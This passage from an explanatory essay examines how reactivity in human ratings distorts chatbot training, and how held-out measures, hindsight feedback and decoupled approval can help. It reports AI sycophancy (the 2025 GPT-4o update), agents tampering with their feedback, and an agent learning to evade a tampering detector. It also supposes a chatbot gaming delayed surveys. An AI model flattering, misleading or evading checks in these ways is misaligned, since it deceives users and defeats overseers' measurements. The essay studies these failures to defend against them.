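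GPT-4o's effect on attitudes partly passes the duration test, one of the four tests of a real change. The petition experiments provide some evidence on the sacrifice test, though the sacrifices were small. In each case, the researchers who supplied the chatbot also asked for the answer or signature, so neither study included the tests that need an independent questioner.

None of these results shows whether the gain from optimisation passes any of the tests. Hackenburg and colleagues compared optimised and unoptimised chatbots using the same questions in the same session, when any extra politeness from participants would have been strongest. A disguised follow-up like the one in Miami would be more informative, but it would have to detect a much smaller difference.

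Suppose 40% of the reward model's gain for open models lasted for a month, leaving 0.93 points. The second study estimated the original gain with a standard error of 0.22 points, using about 19,300 people. Answers after a month are harder to predict from people's starting views, which in the first study increased the standard error of GPT-4o's effect by a third for one conversation and by half for the other. With the same increase, a follow-up would need roughly 15,000 to 20,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the remaining gain. Nearly everyone who talked to the open chatbots in the second study might have had to return for the follow-up.

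## Are ratings of AI replies distorted by the act of rating?

Companies that train chatbots on approval want to know what people think of a reply, not whether it changed their minds about something else. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot whether she was right to shout at a neighbour who blocked her drive, and she rates its answer 80 out of 100. In Y = A + R + E, A is now her opinion of that answer.

Some of the problems in persuasion studies matter less here. Nadia has no earlier rating of the reply to stay consistent with, and an annotator who compares two unlabelled replies can't easily tell which one the company hopes will win. But the rating request may come from the same system Nadia is rating, just after she has received its assessment of her behaviour.

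### Politeness to a computer

If the author of a book phones to ask how you liked it, you will probably be kinder than if a stranger asks. Reeves and Nass (1996) used this example to explain why people gave a computer better marks when it asked about its own performance than when a different computer asked.

*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) describes two experiments on this question. In the first, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated it on the same machine, on another identical machine or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine rated it more favourably. If the groups were equal, each had only ten people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

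People seem to make less effort for computers than for other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to appease or engage an interviewer labelled "human" than one labelled "computer". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated the same AI-written replies about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale if they thought a person had written them. They may have been more polite to a person, or they may have valued human advice more.

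Users who see a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply are in much the same position as the people who evaluated a computer on its own screen. If they are equally polite about every reply, the politeness cancels out. But if they are more polite about warm replies than curt ones, training will favour warmth even when they privately think the curt reply was better. The early experiments didn't compare warm and curt computers, so they can't show how large this difference is. Annotators who rate other people's conversations on a separate site probably have less reason to be polite.

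### Predictions, order and being checked

Showing people a predicted rating can shift their own rating towards it. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of a film recommendation site to rate films again while looking at predictions, some of which the researchers had made too high or too low. The users' ratings moved in the same direction. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found that ratings of television programmes and jokes shifted roughly in proportion to the error in the displayed prediction, and that the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

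If a rater moves a share w of the way from her own opinion A to the displayed prediction p, then

Y = A + w(p − A), so R = w(p − A).

Suppose a user thinks a film deserves 3 stars, the site predicts 4, and seeing the prediction moves her rating 30% of the way towards it. She gives 3.3 stars, so the site's error looks like 0.7 stars when it is really 1. Some of the shift may be a real change of opinion, because Adomavicius and colleagues later found that recommendations also affected how much people would pay for songs.

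Chatbots rarely show raters a predicted rating, but raters often see other replies, and an ordinary answer looks better beside a bad one. Question order can also matter, since an annotator who has just rated a reply's friendliness may give friendliness more weight when rating its overall quality. Randomising the order prevents this from consistently favouring one reply, but each rating still depends partly on what came before it.

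Paid annotators may also know that the company compares their answers with those of other annotators. Someone who prefers a blunt reply but expects the others to choose a gentle one can protect her pay by choosing the gentle one. Her answer then reflects her guess about what the others will choose. If many annotators do this, they will agree closely even if few prefer the gentle reply.

### Rating the same thing twice

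In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) investigated the more basic possibility that some people have no stable opinion to report. They tested whether people give similar ratings to similar material, using two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies in their own conversations. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, so it contains no ratings of AI replies.

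Ghafouri and colleagues used a computer model of meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Typical rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

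The PRISM figures don't fit together well. If four pairs in five differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by about 60 on average for the overall average to be 23.7. A check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gives an inconsistency rate of about 55%, which fits the average and the typical rater's share better.

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 of those also had the same reply. In the other pairs, people may have rated the replies differently because one was better.

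The strongest evidence is the 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were all the same. The ratings in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs by the explanation they found most plausible:

| Explanation | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
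| Confusion or careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

These examples can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers classified only pairs that had already failed the consistency test. The classification is also partly circular. They assigned a pair to "no real opinion" largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about such content, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 pairs of greetings and similar pleasantries in that category. Raters may also have had a reason to rate the same greeting differently, because PRISM participants began each conversation by rating replies from up to four chatbots side by side, and "Hi there!" might be the best reply in one set and the dullest in another.

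### How wording changes judgments of harm

The PluriHarms analysis uses only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged the prompts equivalent in three of the pairs, and 16.7% of the ratings of those pairs differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

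The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording seems to have shifted people's answers in a consistent direction. Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app produced almost as many large disagreements, but their averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so errors in opposite directions seem to have cancelled out. Of the two pairs, only the reactor prompts would train a reward model to score one wording as more harmful than the other, which would be a mistake if the two prompts are equivalent.

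In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, and 7.9% of ratings put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other people might judge the pairs differently. They also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) gave inconsistent ratings to reworded material.

The threshold also matters. In a larger set of PluriHarms pairs, 37% differed by at least 15 points, but only 15% differed by at least twice the standard deviation of the rater's own differences.

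### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding the less consistent half of raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%). They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, used 50 as the boundary between harmless and harmful, and compared the verdicts with those from draws that included all raters. Using only the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 prompts (7.3%). The paper says that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the verdict in 18.6% of cases, but that figure appears to add the two percentages together.

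Even that rate may not apply to ordinary data. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, with 64% from the middle three of 11 harm levels, so even a small shift can change a verdict. Removing a random half of the raters would probably change some verdicts too, but they don't report how many.

The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent raters raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.2 points as the resulting shift.

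This part of the study is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. For each rater, the researchers divided the variance of ratings within a theme, such as child harm, by the variance they would expect if they grouped that person's ratings at random. A low ratio counts as consistent. But the prompts within a theme range from mild to plainly dangerous. A careful rater who gives five child-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will have a higher variance than someone who gives them all 90. The second person will look more consistent as well as stricter, which could produce some of the 13-point gap.

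### Replies to critics

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that reward models can already allow for noisy raters. They argue that raters with no opinion need different treatment from raters whose opinion depends on wording, and that a single noise model may hide the difference. They also dispute that errors average out in large datasets, because inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were more lenient, though this argument depends on how well they measured inconsistency.

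Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and wording of the prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so companies can't remove it by excluding one kind of person. Critics also say repeated ratings cost too much. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that repeating a small share of items would be enough to find severe problems.

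They concede more to the objection that the problem might be rare or have little effect on finished chatbots, and agree that this needs larger studies. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent ratings, or giving them less weight, improves a reward model.

### Inconsistency is not reactivity

If Nadia rates the same reply twice and her opinion hasn't changed, the difference between her ratings is

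Y₂ − Y₁ = (R₂ − R₁) + (E₂ − E₁).

Asking someone to rate a reply twice can't reveal politeness that raises both ratings equally. A rater who privately thinks a reply deserves 70 might add 10 points out of politeness each time, so the difference between her two ratings, R₂ − R₁, is zero. Another rater might give the same reply 60 and then 80 because he misread it the first time. His ratings are inconsistent, but the act of rating didn't cause the difference.

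The two problems also affect training differently. Suppose 80% of people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, but 30% of choices are random. Reply 1 then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of comparisons. The gap between the two replies' scores in a reward model shrinks from about 1.4 to 0.9, but reply 1 still scores higher. Now suppose that only 45% of people prefer a flattering reply, but 20% of raters choose it out of politeness whatever they think. The flattering reply wins 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 56% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer the reply that most people like less. Removing inconsistent raters wouldn't help, because everyone could give the same answer again the following week.

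### The GPT-4o episode

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a reply can win approval without being good. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

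Before launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

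In an earlier explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither explanation suggests that users pretended to like replies they disliked. People who click a thumbs-up button are usually alone and unpaid, so they have less reason to please anyone than study participants do. Politeness may have contributed, but the simplest explanation is that many users liked the replies when they read them.

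Raters can also sincerely approve of a wrong reply because they haven't noticed the error. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train language models to answer reading-comprehension and programming questions, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training made the answers no more accurate, but it made people accept wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. Like the simulated flight customers in the study by Williams and colleagues, Wen's raters would presumably have changed their ratings if they had known the truth.

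### Do people really prefer flattery?

Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond when a chatbot takes their side. In their most realistic experiment, 800 US adults discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. Compared with those who met the disapproving chatbot, participants who met the flattering one:

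- rated its replies 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66);
- were 0.61 points more willing to use it again;
- felt 1.03 points more in the right;
- were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

Flattery also changed what participants in these experiments said about themselves and the other person, which suggests that it does more than make people polite to a chatbot. They often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair", which also suggests that they meant their ratings. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

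The evidence is still mostly self-reported. Participants said they would return to the chatbot, but the researchers didn't observe whether they did. The paper's description of the procedure suggests that participants judged their own behaviour before they rated the chatbot. If so, some who had just said they were right may have rated it highly to be consistent, because it had agreed with them.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. They show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not how much of that preference comes from liking praise and how much from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues had found that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

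People may also like the tact that often comes with flattery. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, asked 200 people to compare pairs of replies that all told someone they were in the wrong. One reply in each pair had been rewritten to acknowledge the person's point of view while keeping the verdict. Raters scored rewritten human comments 1.50 points out of seven higher than the originals, but rewritten AI replies only 0.13 higher, probably because AI replies were already more tactful. Raters who agreed that the person was in the wrong also preferred tact, so the preference didn't depend on sympathy for that person's side.

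The raters in this study judged replies to strangers, and might have been less generous about tactful criticism of their own behaviour. Still, a company that penalised every pleasant reply would also discourage tact. Isley and colleagues found that tact and siding with the user are hard to separate in practice. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive also made it side more with users. When it first wrote a reply and then revised only the manner, it became more tactful and its verdicts barely changed.

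A high rating for a bad reply can therefore have several causes, and they call for different tests:

| Why Nadia rates the reply highly | Would she rate it lower in private? | Would she rate it lower if she knew all the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| She enjoys hearing that she was right to shout | No | Perhaps not |
| She believes its false claim that blocking a drive is always a crime | No | Probably |
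| She doesn't want to be rude to the chatbot | Yes | No |

Only the last case is measurement reactivity. If people like flattery, it would still score well in a perfectly private and honest survey, and might score even higher, since some people who enjoy praise are probably embarrassed to say so. Measuring more accurately what users sincerely like at that moment can't settle whether a company should give it to them, because that is a question about the learning target. Asking Nadia again after she has spoken to her neighbour might show whether she still thinks the advice was good.

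### Satisfaction surveys on platforms

Video and social media platforms use surveys partly because ranking by clicks and viewing time can promote content that people regret. When a platform asks how well a video matches someone's interests, it is asking about its own choice, like the computer that asked about itself. The answers can distort the platform's ranking if people are more reluctant to admit liking some videos than others.

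In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users to judge posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen and posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm showed them more political posts that were angry or hostile to the other side, but users did not say they preferred the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, though it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

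People may sincerely not want angry posts but be unable to resist replying to them, in which case the survey is a better guide than engagement. Or they may enjoy the posts more than they admit. Suppose a user really likes an angry post at 50 and a recipe at 45, but takes 10 points off her rating of the angry post because it embarrasses her. The recipe will rank first in the survey, although she prefers the angry post. Engagement data can't show which explanation is right, because she would reply to the angry post in either case.

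Evidence about whether people stay on a platform is more useful, because they don't stay to make a good impression on a survey. Cunningham and colleagues found that asking users about individual items can help a platform keep them. This suggests that the answers contain real information about what people value, but embarrassment could still distort answers about particular kinds of content. A platform could test for this by randomly assigning users to a feed with fewer angry posts and checking whether those who said they disliked such posts stay longer than similar users in the ordinary feed.

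## How can a learning target be protected from reactivity?

A platform that checks its survey answers against user retention is using retention as a held-out measure, which it never uses to train or select the system. This works because optimisation strengthens only the kinds of reactivity that raise the learning target. If developers train a chatbot on ratings that users give at the end of a conversation, users' politeness at that moment raises its score. Their politeness in a survey that a polling firm sends two weeks later doesn't raise the score, as long as the developers never train on those answers.

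Suppose optimisation raises the immediate rating by 6 points but the rating two weeks later by only 2. Some of the 4-point difference may be real change that faded, and the developers can estimate how much from the original chatbot. If the original chatbot's effect falls from 9 points to 6 over the same two weeks, a real gain of 6 should fall to about 4. Fading would then explain about 2 of the 4 missing points, and the rest would need another explanation, such as extra politeness towards the optimised replies.

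A held-out measure fails if people have the same reasons to adjust their answers to it as they had for the target. A second slider at the end of the same session would be biased by the same politeness. Disguised follow-ups and list experiments are less vulnerable to this problem, but they need many more people.

### Leave some users unmeasured

A company can also choose some users at random and ask them nothing until the study ends. Their final answers show how the chatbot affects people who haven't been questioned along the way. In the earlier example of two chatbots, a company with such a group would have seen that B was more persuasive for most users.

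French and colleagues drew up the 14 MERIT recommendations for health trials from evidence reviews and an expert workshop. The recommendations include two versions of this idea. One is a large, simple trial with no baseline measurement, which relies on randomisation to make the groups alike. The other is to measure the supposed mechanism of a treatment in only a subset of participants. If the mechanism is right, the treatment should affect it more strongly than it affects the main outcome, so fewer people are needed to detect the effect. A persuasion study could ask only one participant in five how much they learned and whether they enjoyed the chat.

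The unmeasured users still answer one question at the end, and they can adjust that answer like anyone else. French and colleagues add that people may change merely because they expect to be measured, so a company that announces the final survey in advance loses part of the benefit. The chatbot also mustn't have information about who will be surveyed, or training could teach it to treat those users differently.

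### Ask once the consequences are known

Nadia may rate a chatbot's advice 80 out of 100, then a week later regret following it. Hindsight feedback means collecting her rating after she knows how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version that requires no waiting. After a user acts on the advice, a language model simulates what happens next, and an evaluator sees this outcome before rating the conversation. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so even if it is inaccurate, the chatbot can't raise its score by creating false hopes.

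In the main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the products' features only from the chatbot. Buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

Liang and colleagues trained two chatbots on judgments from a language model playing the customer, one using judgments made before the outcome was known and the other using judgments made afterwards. They then recruited 200 people on Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of the chatbots.

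| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that misled its customers and one that helped them. Among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, higher immediate ratings went with better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no such correlation for the other chatbot, though with about 100 people per chatbot, they could have missed a weak one.

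Participants gave the post-outcome ratings in the same session, just after the researchers had told buyers whether the product was suitable, so a disappointed buyer could easily guess that the researchers expected a lower number. The purchase score is more convincing than these ratings because it depends on what people chose.

Hindsight mainly corrects false expectations. A customer who adds half a star to be nice can still do so after seeing the outcome. Hindsight, like payment for accurate answers, doesn't help much with political opinions such as support for a fuel tax.

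### Rate one reply and send another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed separating the action being rated from the action that could distort the rating. The system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and only the rated action becomes more or less likely.

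Let δ(k) be the undistorted rating of reply k, and let c(a) be the number of points that sending reply a adds to whatever the user rates next. In ordinary training, the user rates the reply that was sent, so the chatbot learns from δ(a) + c(a). With decoupled approval, the chatbot sends reply a but the user rates reply k, so it learns from δ(k) + c(a). Because a and k are independent, c(a) adds the same amount on average to every reply's rating.

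For example, suppose an honest reply deserves a rating of 70 and a flattering one 60, but flattery makes a user add 20 points to her next rating. The chatbot starts by sending each reply half the time, so the average bonus is 10 points.

| | Ordinary training | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 70 | 80 |
| Flattering reply | 80 | 70 |

Ordinary training favours flattery, whereas decoupled approval favours the honest reply by 10 points, which is the true difference.

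Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D computer game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. A conventionally trained agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected very few apples. The better of two decoupled agents tampered in 6%, no more often than an agent that gained nothing from tampering. The same agent without decoupling tampered in only 18%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from another change. The researchers rewarded each action according to the supervisor's overall approval of it, which gave the agent no reason to create future opportunities to tamper. The supervisor was an accurate computer program, and people would be less reliable.

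The proof assumes that an action distorts all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because some actions, which they call "self-aggrandizing", raise only their own ratings. Flattery in a chatbot's reply is probably one of these. Nadia has to read a reply to rate it, and praise can please her whether or not the chatbot sends that reply as its answer. A stranger could rate the reply instead, since the praise isn't aimed at him, but he would know less about her quarrel with the neighbour. Decoupling is more promising against distortions that affect every rating, as when a chatbot puts its users in a generous mood.

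### Penalise changes in the user

A recommender can raise its ratings by making its users easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest estimating how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose to infer how preferences evolve. They then simulate the same users with the new recommender and compare the result with "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is how preferences would drift if the recommendations were random.

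The distance between the two is

D = Σ (value of the chosen item under the new preferences − its value under the safe preferences),

averaged over the possible histories. If a viewer's new tastes value each of ten angry videos at 8, and the tastes she would otherwise have developed value them at 3, then D is 10 × (8 − 3) = 50. Designers can flag a recommender with a large D or subtract a penalty for it during training.

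In simulations without real users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on this measure than one that accounted for only the next choice. The next-choice recommender scored 40% worse than one with the penalty. The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and it can't distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones. For example, if a viewer discovered jazz through the recommender and loved it, that change would count against the recommender.

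A persuasive chatbot is meant to change opinions, so penalising every change would defeat its purpose. Developers could penalise only the changes they didn't intend, such as a growing readiness to agree with whatever the chatbot says. They would still have to measure that readiness, and people's answers about it could be reactive too.

### Score the content instead of the audience

A system can't learn to exploit people's answers if its learning target contains none. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) scores social media posts on eight anti-democratic attitudes that social scientists already measure, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. People first rated posts using a detailed coding guide. The researchers then turned the guide into instructions for GPT-4, whose scores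 correlated at 0.75 with the human ones.

Moving high-scoring posts down a prepared feed reduced participants' hostility to the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, whether the scores came from humans (1,380 participants in the whole experiment) or from GPT-4 (558 participants). Although the target contains no survey answers, the evidence that the method works still includes them.

A later field experiment makes a demand effect less likely. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had 1,256 users of X install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next week, it moved hostile political posts down some users' feeds and added such posts to others', while two control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

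| | Change in warmth towards the other party, 0–100 scale | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 | 0.035 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 | 0.036 |

When asked afterwards, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed changes that the researchers hadn't made. People who don't know how their feed was changed can hardly adjust their answers to confirm the effect. This is a big advantage over having a chatbot argue for a tax for ten minutes.

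*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, and neither result meets it. But the two effects go in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted, and the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.003. Surveys inside the feed showed similar effects, although control participants in the first experiment saw those surveys just after a hostile post and may have been reporting passing irritation.

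A content score does not measure how a particular reader reacts. A post that accuses a politician of cheating may be fair or unfair, and a hostility score may not distinguish the two. The score is also still a proxy. If a company trained a chatbot to avoid everything in a coding guide for manipulation, the chatbot might learn forms of manipulation that the guide leaves out.

### Compare the changes with those after deliberation

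Another option is to judge an AI system by whether it changes opinions in the same direction as careful discussion would. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answer questions about policy, read balanced materials, discuss them in small groups, question competing experts and then answer again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and asked 4,088 people to chat with one of six language models, three-quarters of them about the proposals and the rest about travel.

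Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the deliberative polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so answering twice or merely talking to a chatbot doesn't explain the shift. However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the polls but didn't narrow after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been telling people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

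The six models had very similar effects on opinions even though participants liked some much more than others. For instance, participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most questions about the conversation. A company that chose among these models by how much people enjoyed them would have learned little about how they influence opinion.

The comparison does not measure the size of the reactivity. If three proposals shift by 1, 2 and −1 points in a deliberative poll and by 2, 4 and −2 after a chat, the two sets of shifts correlate perfectly, but half of every shift after the chat could be politeness. The polls may also be reactive, because they rely on before-and-after answers from people who know that the organisers are interested in changes of mind.

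Hewitt and colleagues say that developers shouldn't optimise for their benchmark, because a model could produce the same shifts in attitude as deliberation by different means, such as telling users what the deliberators had concluded. A model might also have better information than an old poll's participants did, in which case matching the poll would make the model worse.

### Replace respondents with simulated ones

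Developers can use a language model to simulate survey respondents, as Liang and colleagues did for training. Simulated respondents cost little, do not get tired of surveys and have no feelings to hurt, but their answers may still contain reactivity.

Developers can't assume that a language model simulating a survey respondent is candid. Language models learn from text that people wrote, often for an audience, and then from people's ratings. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave several models personality questionnaires and varied how many questions the models saw at once. Seeing more questions made it easier to infer that this was a personality test, and the answers moved towards the more socially desirable end of each scale. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human answers. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Newer models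 may behave differently.

Even a perfect simulation of survey answers would reproduce Y, including the politeness in it. An imperfect one adds errors that an optimiser can exploit, as with any reward model. Simulated respondents are therefore most useful for training or screening when real people provide the final test, preferably through their choices. Liang and colleagues' study with human customers is a good example.

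### How large an audit has to be

Developers who have optimised a chatbot can estimate how much of the gain is reactivity with a four-cell audit. They randomly assign people to the original or the optimised chatbot, and also randomly decide whether the final survey comes openly from the developers or appears to have nothing to do with them. The results might be:

| | Original | Optimised | Gain |
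|---|---|---|---|
| Survey openly from the developers | 55 | 59 | 4 |
| Apparently unrelated survey | 54 | 56 | 2 |

The interaction is 4 − 2 = 2 points. Half of the apparent gain depends on people knowing who is asking.

As in the Solomon design, an interaction takes far more people to detect than a simple difference. If answers have a standard deviation of s and the effect to detect is d, the number of people needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

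two groups: n = 2 × 7.85 × s²/d² per group

interaction of four cells: n = 4 × 7.85 × s²/d² per cell.

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level and the power. With s = 25:

| Effect to detect | People per group or cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 2 points between two groups | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| Interaction of 2 points | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| Interaction of 2 points, with a pretest correlated at 0.8 | 1,765 | 7,060 |
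| Interaction of 1.16 points, with the same pretest | 5,250 | 21,000 |

The effect in the last row is half of the 2.32 points that the persuasion reward model added for open models. The sample sizes count only people who finish, so the developers would have to recruit about twice as many if half drop out. The stricter threshold of p < 0.005 multiplies every sample size by about 1.7. A pretest can alter the chatbot's effect, so it should be part of an earlier survey that covers many topics and gives no hint of what will follow.

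A company would probably be pleased to find no significant interaction, so it might be tempted to run an audit too small to detect one. Reporting the confidence interval would show whether the audit was large enough. With 4,900 people per cell and no pretest, an estimate of 0.5 points would have an interval from about −0.9 to 1.9, which is narrow enough to rule out an interaction of 2 points. With 500 per cell, the interval would run from about −3.9 to 4.9 and rule out very little.

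Not every study needs an audit on this scale. French and colleagues think measurement bias is often small enough to ignore, and they reserve four-group designs for trials with several warning signs, such as self-reported outcomes, participants who know which treatment they received, a short follow-up and showing people their own scores. Studies of persuasive chatbots often have most of these features. French and colleagues also warn that participants may use measurements for their own ends, for instance by exaggerating a treatment's benefits to make it more widely available. Users fond of a chatbot could rate it highly to stop a company from replacing it.

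Some of the MERIT advice takes almost no extra effort to follow. Researchers can give all groups the same questions at the same times, drop questions they don't intend to analyse and state in advance how they will test for reactivity. However, the recommendations are based on expert judgment about health trials and were not designed for a system that searches for weaknesses in the measure.

### Consent and privacy

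The audit works only if some people don't realise that the survey concerns the chatbot, which makes informed consent harder. French and colleagues describe a similar case with pedometers. People walk more when they can read their step count, but not when they wear a sealed device that researchers have described as a "posture monitor". French and colleagues accept that researchers may sometimes withhold information like this if the study has scientific merit, the protocol justifies the omission to an ethics committee, and people learn the truth as soon as possible.

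A survey panel could ask its members to agree in advance that some surveys will evaluate products they have used, and that they will be told which surveys only afterwards. This avoids telling members anything false. They may become a little suspicious of every survey, but they won't know which answer would please whom. Piccardi and colleagues' participants agreed to the study and installed the extension themselves, but most still didn't notice what it did.

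Covert measures of behaviour raise a harder problem because they threaten users' privacy. To learn whether a chatbot led Nadia to sign a petition, the company has to link her name on the petition to her conversation. The combined record reveals her politics, which European data-protection law treats as especially sensitive, and the company could use it to target her more effectively next time. An independent organisation could do the matching and report only group totals. Leaving users unmeasured reveals less, but it requires no such records.

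### When a check becomes a target

All these protections weaken if developers optimise against them. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. They then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the detector fired. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and did so undetected in 46% of all episodes. It had learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time.

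A chatbot could get round a delayed survey in a similar way. If developers penalised any fall between the immediate rating and a second rating two weeks later, the chatbot might learn to get users to write down their new opinion and promise to stick to it. Their later answers would then match their earlier ones, whether or not they had been persuaded.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, without training the system on the detector's output. That is safer, but repeated release decisions are also a form of selection. If a check wrongly passes 5% of faulty versions, a company that keeps submitting faulty versions has a 64% chance of getting one through within 20 attempts. Testing that version again on new people would expose most lucky passes, but not a version that passed because of a real weakness in the check. To catch that, the company needs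 a different measure that played no part in choosing the version. It should also report how many versions failed before this one passed.
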